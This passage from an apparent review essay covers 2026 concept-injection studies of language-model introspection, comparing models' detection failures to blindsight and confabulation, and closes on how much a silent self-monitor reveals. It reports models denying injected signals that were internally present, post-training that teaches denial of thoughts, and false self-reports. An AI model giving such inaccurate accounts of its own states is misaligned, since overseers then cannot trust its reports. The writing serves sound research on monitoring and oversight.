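Most trials failed. In one, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." As in blindsight, information influenced the model's behaviour even though the model denied detecting it. Very strong injections could instead lead the model to make claims about its surroundings, such as reporting a speck of dust. This is loosely like mistaking a mental image for sight, although Lindsey interprets it as a sign that the injection has damaged the model's processing.

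*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9 per cent of coherent trials and Llama on 31.7 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, which had none (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept on at most 13.9 per cent of trials, and Llama on at most 12.9 per cent.

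Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it, as when someone who half-sees a wolf says "dog". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people combine a real signal that something has happened with an invented story about its content. The models could also be compared with P4 and GY, who sometimes knew that something had appeared but not what it was, though neither of them kept giving the same wrong answer.

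Some of the apparent detections were false. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to generate the claim that another model had received an injection as the claim that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it generated the claim that it felt as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the settings in which reports about the model itself clearly outnumber these false claims.

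There was also evidence of detection in trials where the models answered no. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed it. Evidently, a signal of the injection formed but did not reach the models' reports.

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), found a likely reason in another open model, Gemma 3 27B. Some components produce a default answer of "no". Others respond to an injected pattern and switch off the default, but if they respond too weakly, the "no" stands. The model's "no" is therefore a default that nothing interrupted rather than the result of a search, as in the "no news is good news" account of unnoticed visual loss.

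Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, also teaches models to refuse certain requests and to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the model's activity associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

Signal detection theory offers a simple interpretation. If the evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread, hits of 63.8 per cent and false alarms of 7.3 per cent imply a sensitivity of

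d′ = 0.35 + 1.45 ≈ 1.8.

With the same sensitivity and a criterion strict enough to allow only 10.8 per cent hits, false alarms would occur about once in 850 trials, which would easily look like 0 per cent in an experiment. The original model may therefore have had the same evidence all along but applied a much stricter criterion for saying yes, as Phillips believes GY does. This is only a consistency check, since removing a direction could also have changed the evidence. The researchers who made the measurements do describe the ability as underelicited, meaning that ordinary testing does not bring it out.

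### Introspection or anomaly detection?

The most persistent criticism is that models may detect an irregularity without representing it as their own state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection can be accurate but asks whether the model is representing its own states or only responding to something odd, as a smoke alarm detects smoke in a house without representing the house. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that models cannot reliably tell an intervention on their internal states from a change in their input, as one would expect if they detected only that something was odd.

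*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rejects the contrast. Under Lindsey's conditions, detecting a change to one's internal state is introspection if the report depends on the change internally and does more than translate it directly into words. In the study's test, the model chooses among ten positions or "none", so a general tendency to say yes would not produce the right answer.

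Another follow-up, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), found that some of the components that report planted anomalies also help report the model's ordinary internal signals, which arise without tampering. This makes it less likely that injection experiments test an ability with no other use. The paper leaves open whether a model without further training has privileged access.

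Current evidence suggests that some models can detect some changes to their internal states by an internal route, though unreliably and often without identifying what changed. Training can greatly improve detection, and one specially trained model detected 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms. But training may create a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general ability, so this result does not show that the model's other statements about itself are reliable.

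### Limits of the clinical analogy

The table lists where each comparison comes from.

| Monitoring fault | Clinical comparison | Origin of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Task intact, monitor cut off | Blindsight, if it is unconscious vision | Phua |
| Report without input | Anton syndrome | Inference |
| No error signal | Unnoticed loss of vision | Inference |
| Explanation detached from process | Split-brain confabulation | Inference |
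| Detection with an invented content | Nisbett and Wilson's account of healthy people | Lederman and Mahowald |

A major difference is that language models learn to talk about themselves from human writing. Lindsey points out that their training data include many demonstrations of introspection, which they can imitate whether or not they introspect. People also learn the words from others, but H.S. had once seen scissors, and her doctors needed a special explanation for why she claimed to see them when she was blind. A language model's training to produce fluent descriptions is enough to explain why it would describe itself fluently but without basis.

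A model's true statements about itself are suspect for the same reason. A model that describes itself as a neural network may be repeating what it learned in training without inspecting anything. Denials are also unreliable, since post-training can teach a model to deny having thoughts. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time when there was one and 42.3 per cent of the time when there was none.

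Unlike neurologists studying a patient, researchers studying a model can choose the cause, change one component, run the same system with and without the change, and read an internal signal that never reaches the report. When GY says "no", nobody knows whether a strict criterion suppressed a signal, but Lederman and Mahowald could check for such a signal inside Qwen. These measurements can show where information about a state gets lost, but not whether there was any experience of that state. Injection is also unnatural, and Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary use.

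### What a silent monitor tells an engineer

How much can one conclude when a monitor reports nothing wrong? Let h be the probability that a system is healthy before anyone consults the monitor, d the probability that the monitor reports a fault when there is one, and f the probability that it reports a fault when there is none. If the monitor is silent, the probability that the system is healthy is

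h(1 − f) / [h(1 − f) + (1 − h)(1 − d)].

If d equals f, this reduces to h, and the absence of a report gives no evidence about whether there is a fault. The table applies the formula to Gemma's reports about injected concepts, treating an injection as the fault and assuming that half the trials contain one.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none | Silences that are correct | Reports that are correct |
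|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% | 49% | 49% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| After removing the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 72% | 90% |

The middle row is the most dangerous to misread. The monitor looks excellent because every alarm is genuine, but when there is no alarm, the chance that the system has no fault is barely better than a coin toss. Likewise, the patients who reported losing half their sight were more believable than the people who said their sight was normal.

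If faults are rare, even a weak monitor is usually right when it reports no fault, just as the people in the street were usually right when they said their sight was normal. People may therefore think the monitor is better at detecting faults than it is.

A broken monitor may also give a reading that looks normal, as when the confidence of Phua's lesioned agents stuck at 0.54. So engineers need to plant known faults and count how many the monitor detects, and include fault-free trials to count false alarms. Concept injection does this for language models. For vision-language models, Asadi and colleagues recommend routinely withholding the image and checking whether the answer changes.

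An external check can help where self-monitoring fails. Miah and colleagues used a separate, fixed program to judge whether the image matched the question before releasing a model's answer. The program alone reduced the mirage rate to 7.5 per cent, and combining it with other methods brought the rate to between 5.9 and 7.2 per cent. When the program flags no mismatch, that result is only as reliable as its tested miss rate allows, and the program would need retesting whenever the kinds of images or questions changed.
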